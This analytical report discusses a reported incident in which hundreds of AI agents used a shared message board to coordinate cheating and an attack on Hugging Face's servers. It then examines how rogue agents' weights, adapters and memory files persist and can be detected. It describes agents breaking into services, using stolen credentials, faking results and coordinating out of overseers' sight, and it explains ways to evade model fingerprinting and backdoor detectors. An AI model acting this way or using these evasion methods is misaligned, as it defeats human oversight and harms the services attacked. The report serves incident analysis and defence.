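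A search for agents that had used the board found 1,074 running on the research model and 122 on Sol. If the 95% and 5% shares apply to the 700 attackers, roughly 62% of the research model's agents (665) and 29% of Sol's (35) joined the attack.

This comparison resembles a swap test but lacks its controls. The Sol agents may have started at different times, or had different tasks or less time. Wijk and colleagues also don't say how many agents OpenAI launched on each model, so we can't compare how likely the two were to find the board. One Sol agent repeated the method for running commands on Hugging Face's servers, so the attack didn't depend entirely on the research model's weights. But Sol agents might never have found that method themselves.

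OpenAI had also reduced the usual safeguards for the tests, but only those outside the weights. The models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests and without the system prompts that OpenAI uses in its products. Wijk and colleagues report that neither model was "helpful-only", the usual term for a version without refusal training. They did not test the classifiers but think these would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. If so, the same weights could have produced the same attempts with much less damage.

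The tasks clearly contributed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually the ones with impossible tasks. But an impossible task wasn't enough. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents and 30% of them had impossible tasks, those 6,000 agents would be five times as many as ever used the board.

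The early signs of this behaviour didn't require a hacking task either. They appeared during ordinary tasks that happened to be impossible. In May, during training, an agent couldn't open the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet and tried to break into Artifactory to reach the internet. A few days later, another agent couldn't access a protein database it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it.

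OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. This is true of their methods, but their aim was less clearly rogue, since most of the attackers were still trying to get a passing score, as OpenAI had asked. However, some agents risked their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the others. One agreed to such an experiment after reasoning that it should "obey collective". Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to form a collective, though training the research model to cooperate may have encouraged it.

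### What the message board contributed

OpenAI had already wiped an earlier message board in Artifactory, where agents had been leaving notes for one another since May. In late June some of them gained administrator access to Artifactory, and their activity eventually caused an outage. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and limited the requests agents could make. Testing resumed the next day. On 8 July agents started communicating through Artifactory again, this time mostly by putting messages in folder names instead of files.

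So deleting the text was not enough to prevent a new board while the models, the kind of task and the shared service remained. OpenAI adds that it had trained the research model while the earlier board existed. If using that board had helped agents complete their training tasks, training may have made the model more likely to look for other agents. In that case, erasing the messages would have left part of their influence in the weights. Neither report establishes that this happened, and Wijk and colleagues were not asked to investigate training.

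The board had a more obvious effect once the attack was under way. On the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on it were involved. After an agent confirmed that the malicious dataset could read private files, the share rose to over 90%. OpenAI didn't retrain the models or give them new tasks during those hours, so the change almost certainly came from what the agents read. But the messages gave them two reasons to join, a method that worked and evidence that many other agents were already using it.

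Other tests by Anthropic, which SecurityWeek also describes, suggest that both reasons could matter. In one, 45 agents looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and shared their findings on a forum. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found far more vulnerabilities than agents working separately, although the cost of each finding was similar when both searched the same code. Other tests found that agents tend to abandon information that only they hold when the rest of the group seems to agree on something else. Agents with the same model and prompt also tend to make the same decisions, which would make a sudden rush to one target more likely. None of these tests used OpenAI's research model.

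The board also let a project continue under a new agent. The agent that started the board was running short of time when another arrived with the same task and much more time left. The first agent sent the second a file of its findings and plans, and the second became one of the main organisers, sending hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues chose at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the second agent. Under the restart test, the file was probably more valuable than anything in either agent's original instructions, which OpenAI could reproduce at any time.

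It is less clear how much the coordinators mattered to the attack on Hugging Face. At about 01:30 on 12 July many agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigation had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. The loss of the coordinators might explain this, but so might the loss of many of the agents they were coordinating, or the attack's failure to find anything useful about the scorer.

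### Why did 700 agents join and the others not?

About 500 agents used the board without taking part in the attack. Most of them probably never had to choose whether to join it, so the fact that they stayed out of it doesn't show that they were more cautious.

Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had already been on the board for some time when the attack began. Over 90% of them joined, making up at least 480 of the 700 attackers. At most about 50 did not join, so the other 450 or so non-attackers were outside this group. Many of those had probably stopped running before the attack started, or found the board too late. This is an inference from the totals, because the investigation doesn't include a breakdown of the non-attackers.

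Most of the agents that joined seem to have thought joining would help with their tasks. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasons stated by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and many of the 100 gave more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
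| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting their target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

So only a quarter mentioned an assignment. The rest could have joined because of the board without anyone on it telling them to. Wijk and colleagues didn't check these classifications in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it.

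At least one agent did refuse, deciding to stay away after it noticed that another agent was probably uploading malicious datasets. Others set narrower limits. One continued to use stolen credentials but avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Another wanted to email a dataset's owner through a hacked account and asked the board for permission. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. Between three and six agents considered warning a human, but none did.

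The agent that refused probably had the same weights as most of the attackers, since about nine in ten agents on the board used the research model. It may have refused because it had read different messages, or by chance. A language model usually generates text with some randomness, and a small early difference can lead to a different decision later. Running the agent again from the same point, perhaps 100 times, would show whether it usually refuses.

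### What nobody can yet separate

The model, the safeguards, the tasks and the board are four possible causes. If each had only two settings, there would be 16 combinations. The transcripts cover only a few of these, because although they include two models and a mixture of tasks, almost every agent had used the board and all of them had reduced safeguards. One agent justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and "peers doing it". It cited two of the causes, but this doesn't show whether either would have been enough alone.

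The large number of agents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 700 attackers were reading and responding to the same messages, so their runs were not independent. If the agent that found the first way into Hugging Face had run out of time a day earlier, perhaps none of the others would have attacked. For a swap test, the whole attack is closer to a single run than to 700.

Repeating it would mean setting up a closed copy of the environment with an imitation of Hugging Face, then running many whole groups of agents. The researchers would vary which model each group used (the research model or Sol), whether the group had a board, and its tasks and safeguards. This would be expensive, since the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits just to analyse the original transcripts.

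Outsiders also couldn't run the most important comparison, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack. Wijk and colleagues couldn't question it or try it on other tasks. The Decoder reports that METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data. Running the models would make swap tests possible, and studying the training data could show whether training had taught the research model to look for message boards.

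The records are not entirely reliable. At least 96 transcripts contain faked results, because agents had found a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this method, but can't rule out more convincing fakes. They also relied heavily on Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and may have made the agents' reasoning seem more innocent than it was.

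OpenAI's report does describe one accidental change of model. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model searched Artifactory, found code and encrypted key material that earlier agents had left there, and used these to give themselves administrator access. The new model had different training, yet its agents could continue from the old agents' files. Nobody knows whether they would have gained that access without the files, because there was no matching run in which the files were missing.

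## How many copies of each part exist, and what does it take to restart the agent from them?

Someone can restart a stopped agent only if at least one copy of every necessary part survives. The agents that reused old files in Artifactory on 19 July already had a capable model and a harness, so only the files had to survive. An agent with an adapter or private weights also needs a surviving copy of those, and whether a restart is possible will usually depend on the part with the fewest copies.

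Nobody has counted the surviving copies of any of these parts. Published figures give a rough idea of the number for base models and harnesses, but little idea for adapters and none for a closed model's weights. Still, the numbers differ so much between parts that rough estimates are enough to rank them.

### Base models

Hugging Face, the main public repository, held more than three million public models by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn survey. The most widely used family is Alibaba's Qwen. In August, Hugging Face put Qwen's 2026 downloads at 2.045 billion, according to the Russian news report *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (2026), while Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion. Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) gives Alibaba's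 figure as a six-month total and puts 2026 downloads at 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

The two Qwen totals don't necessarily conflict, because Hugging Face counts only activity on its own site and Alibaba also distributes its models through ModelScope. But both totals cover more than 460 different models, and an agent with an adapter needs one particular model. Downloads are also very uneven. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. About half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads.

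Many of these downloads are of models far too small to run a capable agent. The median downloaded model in 2025 had only 406 million weights. Large models are also widely downloaded, though less than small ones. Hugging Face compared the ten most popular models in each of several size classes and found that the median model with 1 to 9 billion weights had only about four times as many downloads as the median model with more than 100 billion. theCUBE Research puts Qwen's downloads at about 55 times those of Moonshot, which makes the large Kimi models, but that would still give Moonshot roughly 37 million.

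### Why a download is not a surviving copy

Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains that Hugging Face counts a download when it receives a request for certain files in a model's repository. One person or automated tool can generate several downloads. For example, a company that tests its software 100 times a day might fetch a small model onto a fresh virtual machine each time and then wipe the machine, which would add 100 downloads a day but leave no lasting copies. Hugging Face can also count the same download twice for some file formats.

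Even people who keep copies may delete them before long, because weight files take up a lot of disk space and a better model soon comes along. Hugging Face estimates that engagement with a new model lasts about six weeks on average.

On the other hand, download figures leave out many copies. Someone can download a model once and install it on 50 office computers, and companies that rent out open-weight models keep copies on their own servers.

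Suppose a model has a million downloads, 99% of them are automated or repeated, and people later delete 90% of the remaining copies. That leaves 1,000 copies. These percentages are invented and probably too high, but even that many copies, held by many different people, would be far too many to track down.

A very large open-weight model could be a temporary exception, because for the first few weeks after release it might have far fewer copies than its public availability suggests. The *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026), which covers the four weeks to 14 July, lists about 11,800 downloads for Tencent's Hy3, a model with 299 billion weights released on 2 July. On the same assumptions, only about 12 copies would survive outside Tencent and Hugging Face. The true number is probably higher, since automated tests mostly download small models.

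### Adapters

A *derivative* is a new version of an existing model, such as a fully fine-tuned model, an adapter, a compressed version or a merger of several models. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with another 180 to 210 appearing each day. Alibaba claimed over 300,000 that month. 凤凰网 reported more than 170,000 by the end of November. None of these counts shows how many are adapters.

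We would learn little about a particular rogue agent from even an exact count of public adapters. Copies of a base model are interchangeable, but 10,000 public adapters are 10,000 different files, and restarting the agent requires the one that shaped its behaviour or something very similar. If that adapter was public, it might well belong to the half of all models with fewer than 200 downloads, so a few dozen surviving copies would be a reasonable guess. If it was private, there might be only one or two.

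An adapter may also depend on a rare base model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, traces family trees that run through many generations. If one person retrains a Qwen model and another trains an adapter on the result, the adapter will work properly only with the retrained version, which could have very few copies even though the original Qwen model has many. Such cases are a minority. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of 851,000 models, only 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps removed from an original.

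### Harnesses, agent files and closed weights

A *fork* is a copy of a software project that someone makes under their own account on a code-hosting site such as GitHub. OpenClaw had 77,300 forks on 19 May 2026 (Star History, *openclaw/openclaw*, 2026) and 87,800 on 15 November (Trendshift, *openclaw/openclaw*, 2026), when it was still gaining about 45 a day. These figures leave out the copies on users' own machines, and other harnesses could do much the same job. The harness is therefore unlikely to be the scarcest part, unless the agent relies on a heavily modified private one.

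An agent's persona and memory usually start with one working copy each, and backups may add a few more. The company that runs the model also receives the persona text with every request and may log it. Publishing a file can make its copies impossible to count, as happened with MJ Rathbun's persona. A memory file is less likely to become public, and because it keeps changing, an old backup is only a partial copy.

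For a closed model, the number of holders matters more than the number of copies. A laboratory with millions of users may have thousands of copies loaded on its servers, but only the laboratory and perhaps a few cloud companies control them. If a rogue agent ran on stolen weights, whoever took them might hold only one or a handful of copies. The laboratory's copies would help the agent only if someone there ran it again or a thief broke in again. Encrypting a model doesn't reduce the number of copies, so whoever holds the key to OpenAI's encrypted research model can still decrypt it.

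### What each part needs before it can run

The numbers of copies below are rough guesses. Only those for base models and harnesses have public figures behind them.

| Part | File size | Likely number of copies | Who holds them | What else it needs to run | Cost of making it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular base model | Gigabytes to about a terabyte | Thousands to millions | Public repositories, companies, individuals | A harness and suitable hardware | A large training run, though another public model may do |
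| Adapter | Usually megabytes | One to a few dozen | Its maker and anyone who downloaded it | The right base model, a harness and hardware | About an hour on one GPU for a small model, given the dataset |
| Bespoke weights | Up to a terabyte or more | A handful of holders | A laboratory, its cloud providers or a thief | A harness and often a group of data-centre GPUs | Another theft, or training on a similar scale |
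| Harness | Megabytes | At least tens of thousands | GitHub and individual users | A model and a computer | Hours or days of programming for a simple one |
| Persona file | Kilobytes | One to a few, or countless once public | The operator, the agent, possibly the model provider | A harness and a capable model | Minutes of writing |
| Memory file | Kilobytes to megabytes | One to a few | The operator and the agent | A harness and a capable model | Possibly months of activity, and some contents may be impossible to recover |

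An agent that consists only of text is the easiest to restart, and its main running cost is the model. 凤凰网 reports that in DeepSWE, a software engineering test that uses the same harness for every model, the open-weight GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average of $3.99 per task. The closed model Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41 per task. An agent that lost access to Claude Fable 5 could continue this kind of work on GLM-5.3 with almost no loss of ability, at less than a third of the cost.

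An agent with an adapter also needs hardware it controls, or a company willing to load a customer's adapter. Custom weights require much more hardware. Just holding a terabyte of weights in memory would take at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. A thief who had the file but not the GPUs would have a copy of the agent but couldn't run it.

### How long the files take to move

The time it takes to send a file is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. A terabyte (8 million megabits) therefore takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days, to send over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second.

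| File | Size | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, memory and notes | 1 MB | 0.8 seconds | 0.008 seconds |
| Rank-32 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model | 170 MB | 2.3 minutes | 1.4 seconds |
| 27-billion-weight model, heavily compressed | 3.9 GB | 52 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 70-billion-weight model | 140 GB | 31 hours | 19 minutes |
| 500-billion-weight model | 1 TB | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours |

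A new server can download an agent's public parts directly. An agent made of a public model and an adapter could therefore send the rest from a home computer in a few minutes, however large the base model was. An agent with bespoke weights has to send the whole weight file.

A nine-day transfer is a serious obstacle for an agent on a home computer, but in a data centre a terabyte might take a couple of hours or less. Compression could also help, provided the compressed model still behaved like the original. The 3.9-gigabyte model in the *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* stores its weights at about one bit each and would fill 54 gigabytes at the usual two bytes. If someone could shrink a terabyte of bespoke weights by the same factor, the file would be about 72 gigabytes and would take 16 hours to transfer on the slow connection.

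### The scarcest part sets the limit

A simple model shows how much the number of copies matters. Let n be the number of copies of a part and q the probability that a clean-up operation destroys any one of them. If the fate of each copy is independent of the others, the probability of destroying them all is q multiplied by itself n times, or qⁿ. The probability that at least one survives is therefore

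1 − qⁿ.

In the table, the number of copies for each part is an assumption chosen to illustrate the formula.

| Part | Copies | Chance that one survives, q = 0.9 | Chance that one survives, q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1,000,000 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| Adapter | 20 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Bespoke weights | 3 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

If each of the adapter's 20 copies independently has a 90% chance of being destroyed, there is an 88% chance that at least one survives. Getting that below 5% would require a chance of more than 99.7% of destroying each copy. For the three copies of bespoke weights, 98.3% would be enough. For a million copies of a base model, each copy's chance of surviving would have to be less than about one in 19 million.

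If an agent needs several parts and their fates are also independent, the probabilities multiply. For a public base model with 20 copies of an adapter, the chance of a restart at q = 0.9 is still about 0.88, because the base model is almost certain to survive. If the agent also needs a memory file with three copies, the chance falls to

0.88 × 0.27 ≈ 0.24.

This is slightly below the 0.27 for the memory file alone. The chance of a restart can't exceed the lowest survival chance among the necessary parts, and the other necessary parts can reduce it further.

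Splitting a model across several devices lets it run on weak hardware but makes it much easier to destroy. In Anthropic's experiment with 15 television boxes, each box held a different piece of the model, so a restart would need at least one copy of all 15 pieces. If there were 20 complete sets (300 boxes) and each box had a 90% chance of being lost (q = 0.9), the chance that every piece survives somewhere would be 0.88^15, or about 14%. With 20 ordinary copies of the whole model, the chance that at least one survives would be 88%.

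### When copies share the same fate

In practice, copies are rarely destroyed independently of each other. If 20 copies of an adapter each had an independent 90% chance of being destroyed, there would be an 88% chance that at least one survived. If all 20 are on one website, and there is a 90% chance that the site removes them all, the chance that any survive falls to 10%, the same as for a single copy. OpenClaw's 87,800 forks are also less secure than that many independent copies would be, because one company hosts them all.

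Copies in the same hiding place also tend to go undetected together. If a thief keeps three copies of stolen weights in storage accounts under one false name, a search that misses one will probably miss them all. Two independent searches that each have a 90% chance of finding a copy have a 99% chance between them. But if the first search fails because nobody knows the false name, repeating it won't help, and investigators would need a different source of information.

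The formula can also mislead when some copies are much harder to find than others. Suppose 18 of 20 copies are public and certain to be destroyed, while the other two are on disconnected drives that nobody knows about and are certain to survive. The average chance of destruction is 90%, so the formula gives an 88% chance that at least one copy survives, but the true chance is 100%. Investigators could easily make this mistake because they can measure their success only on the copies they have found. They might delete all of those and still have no effect on whether someone can restart the agent.

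The number of copies can also change while the deletion is going on. If two of 20 adapter copies survive, each needs to produce nine more to restore the original number. On a slow home connection, uploading nine copies would take about 20 minutes for a 170-megabyte adapter and 83 days for a terabyte of custom weights. An agent might also upload public copies itself to a site such as Hugging Face, which is already a routine task for agents. 凤凰网 reports that software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories there in September 2026.

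### When someone can make a part again

A part with few copies isn't really scarce if someone can easily replace it. Let r be the probability that, after every copy has gone, someone makes a replacement that works well enough. The chance that the part is available then becomes

1 − qⁿ(1 − r).

At q = 0.99, 20 adapter copies have only an 18% chance of leaving a survivor. But if there is a 90% chance that someone trains a suitable replacement, the adapter will be available 92% of the time, and most of the benefit of the clean-up is lost. Someone must have the dataset and a reason to train the replacement, so r depends on people's motives as well as on the cost of a GPU. The dataset also belongs in the reservoir, because deleting an adapter achieves much less if its training examples are still public.

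An agent that consists of text can also switch to another base model. If every copy of Qwen vanished, such an agent could use GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, both of which solved 69% of the tasks in DeepSWE. An adapter for Qwen would be useless with either. Access to new models could become harder, and *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* mentions that Beijing may restrict foreign access to the most powerful Chinese ones. But this would not remove the copies that people abroad already have.

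For bespoke weights, r is close to zero if the agent needs that exact model. If it only needs the same level of ability, public models may catch up. The autumn survey estimates that they lag two to five months behind closed models of similar performance, but the gap is much larger in some fields. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. A rogue agent that used a stolen model to write ordinary software would probably have a public substitute, but one that used it for scientific research might not have one yet.

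For a memory file, r may also be close to zero, because nobody else could supply a password the agent stole or the name of a person it persuaded to help.

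## How could each part be detected?

Investigators must find a copy before they can delete it. A search can miss a copy or raise a *false alarm* over something harmless. False alarms are a particular problem here because rogue agents are probably rare and most of their parts have ordinary uses.

A server that holds a popular base model is still very unlikely to be running a rogue agent. To use invented numbers, if a million servers hold a Qwen model and 100 servers run rogue agents, half of them using Qwen, then a server with Qwen on it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of running a rogue agent. Knowing the model is useful mainly when investigators already suspect the server, because it narrows down which adapters could work there.

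### Exact copies of a file

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code calculated from every byte of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and the chance that two different files share one is small enough to ignore. Someone who knew the hash of a rogue agent's adapter could search many servers for exact copies without sharing the adapter itself.

Changing a single byte of a weights file produces a completely different hash. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) explains that files in the common safetensors format begin with a header listing each matrix's name, number format and position. Renaming a matrix, splitting the file in two or storing the weights at a different precision would change the hash, even though the model would behave the same or almost the same. People do these things for ordinary reasons, so a search by hash can miss copies that nobody tried to disguise. Failing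 to find a match is therefore very weak evidence that no copy is present, although a match is nearly conclusive evidence that one is.

### Testing whether two models are related

Investigators can instead compare the weights directly. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test of whether two models began training from separate random weights. The test relies on the units inside a layer having no natural order, so unit 1 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 1 in a model trained separately. Fine-tuning changes the units slightly but leaves them in the same order.

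For models with the same architecture, the test works as follows:

1. Take the same weight matrix from one layer of each model. Each row holds the weights of one unit.
2. Measure how similar every row in the first matrix is to every row in the second, then pair the rows so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the paired rows are in the same order. If h is the number of rows and d is the difference in position between the two rows of a pair, the rank correlation is r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)).
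4. Convert r into a *p-value*, the probability that two independent models would produce a correlation at least this high.
5. Repeat this for every layer and combine the p-values.

With five rows, each row of a fine-tuned copy would normally pair with the same-numbered row of the original, which gives r = 1. In an unrelated model, rows 1 to 5 might pair with rows 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. The squared differences add up to 26, so r = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Five rows have a 1 in 120 chance of pairing in perfect order at random, but real layers have thousands of rows, so a strong correlation by chance is practically impossible.

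Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One related model, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion more tokens after starting from Llama 2. The p-values for related pairs were often too small for the computer to store, whereas four unrelated models compared with Llama 2 had values between 0.16 and 0.88. In a separate test, the researchers confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2.

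This large gap lets investigators choose a very low false-alarm rate. If they compared one model with three million unrelated models and flagged every p-value below 0.01, they would expect 30,000 false alarms. With a threshold of one in a billion, they would expect 0.003 false alarms and should still catch relatives like those in the study. The p-value calculation assumes that training treats all the units in a layer alike, which standard methods do.

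Someone can also easily defeat the simple test by shuffling a layer's units, which stops the rows from lining up but doesn't change how the model behaves. A sturdier version uses two matrices whose rows must be shuffled together. It matches the rows of each matrix between the two models separately, then checks whether the two matchings agree. This version identified every related pair of models, even when the researchers retrained one of the layer components it examines from scratch.

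However, the sturdier test has no mathematically guaranteed false-alarm rate. In a check on two OLMo models trained on the same data from different random starting weights, the test gave a value of 0.027 at one of four points in training, which would have been a false alarm at the usual 5% threshold.

### Compressed, altered and mixed models

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is designed for quick searches. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, takes about two minutes and combines four kinds of evidence. In its main test, it matched all 13 derived models to the correct parent and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. But the test was small. Even if the 107 comparisons were independent, the result would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of nearly 3%, and at that rate a search of three million models would raise more than 80,000 false alarms.

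Compression alone didn't hide a model's origin. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, a version of Mistral 7B that stored most weights in about four bits each scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model scored 0.003. But the tool can confuse a compressed copy with a lightly fine-tuned one. It labelled one fine-tuned Llama 2 model a compressed copy because it scored 0.9998 against the original. This is a serious weakness for finding a rogue agent, because a small amount of fine-tuning may be what made the model malicious.

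Changes to a model's structure can make its origin harder to detect. The tool found no match for SOLAR, which its developers made by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that removing large parts of a model can defeat fingerprints based on weights. Its own fingerprint, based on how the model's attention responds to text, kept a similarity of at least 0.988 in the same tests.

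A model can also have several parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier tests for looking for only one parent. Its method instead produces a set of likely relatives with a statistical guarantee. When Bin Adil and Aamir examined a model that mixed three others in proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, they estimated the proportions as 37%, 35% and 29%. They had to supply the list of possible parents, and an incomplete list can give misleading proportions.

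None of these comparisons can show that a model learned from another model's text. If a new Qwen model picked up some of a rogue agent's behaviour by training on its output, the weights would link the new model to Qwen, not to the agent. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) looks for finer differences between models trained from the same base, which is closer to what investigators would need. Even so, finding that a model differs in unusual ways from others built on Qwen wouldn't show that it was dangerous.

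### Comparing models by their answers

Investigators can sometimes query a model but can't get its weights. For such cases, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspect model and a possible parent thousands of short, random prompts. They count how often the suspect chooses the same next token as the possible parent, and how often it chooses the same one as each of a group of unrelated "control" models. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control, they conclude that it probably descends from that parent.

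With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models across two collections totaling more than 600 models, and 90% to 95% of its matches were correct. With up to 1,000 prompts, about 95% of its matches were correct, but it missed more related models. More prompts let it detect weaker similarities, some of which came from similar training data rather than shared ancestry.

With only four controls chosen at random, the share of correct matches fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other. That share would also fall in a search where very few models were related to the suspected parent, because false alarms would outnumber real matches. The models had at most 4 billion weights, and Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

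This method could help if someone offered a stolen model as an online service. It would be harder to use on an agent that only sends emails, since the agent's persona and harness affect every reply and investigators may not be able to choose its prompts.

### Scanning adapter files

Most research on dangerous adapters looks for *backdoors*, harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an adapter might work normally until the input includes an unusual word, then produce abuse. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find this unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

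In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) detect backdoored adapters by examining their weights without running the model. They created 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters to train and test the detector. For each adapter, PEFTGuard multiplies the two thin matrices together to get the full change to each attention matrix, stacks these changes layer by layer and feeds them to a small neural network, which classifies the adapter as clean or backdoored. In the main tests on Llama 2 7B, it classified 98.3% to 100% of adapters correctly.

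In those tests, the detector was trained and tested on the same kinds of backdoor. When Sun and colleagues trained it only on backdoors triggered by rare words, it was right 50% of the time on three other kinds, no better than guessing. Training on three kinds and combining several detectors raised accuracy on the fourth to 90–95%. Investigators also need a new detector whenever the base model's matrices have different dimensions.

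An attacker who has PEFTGuard's training data and settings can also alter an adapter to evade detection. Small changes got adapters past PEFTGuard 65% of the time, while the backdoor still worked 79% of the time and normal performance didn't suffer. Larger changes always evaded detection but cut the backdoor's success rate to 46%, which Sun and colleagues see as a considerable drawback for the attacker. But the smaller changes would probably be enough for someone who can try many versions.

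Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) use a much simpler detector in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. A rule such as "when this word appears, give this answer" tends to concentrate an adapter's changes in a few directions. The researchers therefore calculate five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer, mostly measuring how large and how concentrated the changes are. For each of three model families, a detector using these 20 numbers correctly classified all 50 clean and all 50 backdoored adapters in the test set.

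Finding no false alarms among 50 clean adapters is encouraging, but a true rate of almost 6% could give the same result, which would mean nearly 6,000 false alarms on a site with 100,000 clean adapters. The training and test sets also used the same two types of trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) separated its clean and backdoored adapters perfectly using simple measures of how large the changes were, but only on one model with 1.5 billion weights.

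A rogue agent's adapter might have no trigger at all. The adapters in the emergent misalignment experiments made models misbehave in response to ordinary questions, so their weights may not have the concentrated pattern of a backdoor. It isn't known whether detectors trained on triggers would detect them. Investigators could run a model with such an adapter and ask it questions, but the standard questions didn't reveal the misbehaviour of Wang and colleagues' models that cheated on coding tests.

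### Comparing a tuned model with its base

Investigators can learn more by running the same text through the base and tuned models, then subtracting one set of internal activity from the other. The difference comes from the tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) argues that training on a narrow subject leaves traces people can recognise this way. Wang and colleagues used a related comparison to find the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o.

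The method needs the correct base model and enough hardware to run both versions, so it is better suited to examining a suspicious model than to searching millions of models. A trace may also reveal the subject of the training without showing whether the training was harmful. For example, an adapter that gives good medical advice and one that gives bad advice could both leave traces of medicine.

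Merging an adapter into its base removes the adapter file, so a scanner that only looks for such files will miss it. But anyone with the public base can subtract its weights from the merged model's to recover the adapter's changes. If the adapter was rank 32, the difference between the merged and base versions of a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix contains at most 32 independent directions, apart from small rounding errors. Full fine-tuning would usually change many more. Investigators could then apply an adapter detector to the difference. Sun and colleagues treat adapters as this kind of difference, although they built their detector, PEFTGuard, to examine separate adapter files.

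The subtraction can fail. If someone compressed the merged model to four bits per weight, the rounding errors might be as large as the adapter's changes. If they shuffled its units, investigators would first have to restore the original order, perhaps using the row pairing from the independence test. Subtraction is impossible if the base is private. Investigators would also need a reason to examine the model closely, since in a quick search it would probably look like an ordinary relative of a popular model.

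### Recognising and checking agent files

The simplest way to find a persona file is to search for distinctive phrases from it. A search for "scientific programming God", for example, would find exact copies of MJ Rathbun's persona, but also news articles, research archives and discussions of the case. Phrases from OpenClaw's default text are even less useful, because every new installation contains them.

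Anyone can defeat this search by rewording the file, which a language model can do in seconds. "You are one of the world's best scientific coders" would probably have much the same effect on an agent without matching the original phrase. Investigators could search by meaning instead, but they would then also find many harmless agents whose owners wanted a confident, outspoken programmer.

A memory file may contain better search terms, such as a victim's name or an account number. These are harder to reword because the agent may need the exact details, but the agent could still encrypt the file when not using it.

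Someone who runs an agent can also detect changes to its files with an *integrity check*, which stores the hash of an approved SOUL.md and raises an alert if the current file doesn't match. If the agent never has a good reason to edit its persona, there should be few false alarms. Memory is much harder to check this way. The three Discord agents edited their text files many times a day, and almost all of those edits would have caused false alarms.

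Chen and colleagues recommend comparing memory edits with what is normal for the agent's current type of work. Monitoring software can record which file changed, the type of operation, any change in the file's size or permissions, and the time since the previous operation. A sudden deletion of the whole memory file would stand out, but changing a spending limit from £100 to £900 might not, because it alters one character and leaves the file the same size. An attacker could also hide a larger change by spreading it over many small edits, or by making the edits while the agent was busy.

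Another attack removes the agent's permission to read a file without changing the file's contents. Some harnesses treat an unreadable file as missing, so the agent might carry on without its rules. Checking only the contents wouldn't reveal this, so the monitor has to check permissions too. The monitor should also run under a separate account that the agent can't control.

An integrity check can show only whether a file has changed since someone approved it. If the operator had written a hostile persona into the approved version, the file would still pass.

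### Calls to model providers

Model providers can look for suspicious personas and memories in the requests they receive. OpenClaw's default text makes its agents easy to recognise, but many people use OpenClaw for ordinary purposes. Stronger warning signs would be the same distinctive memories suddenly appearing under several unrelated accounts, or requests using one customer's access key starting to come from an unfamiliar server. Even these could have innocent causes, such as an owner restoring a backup on a new machine.

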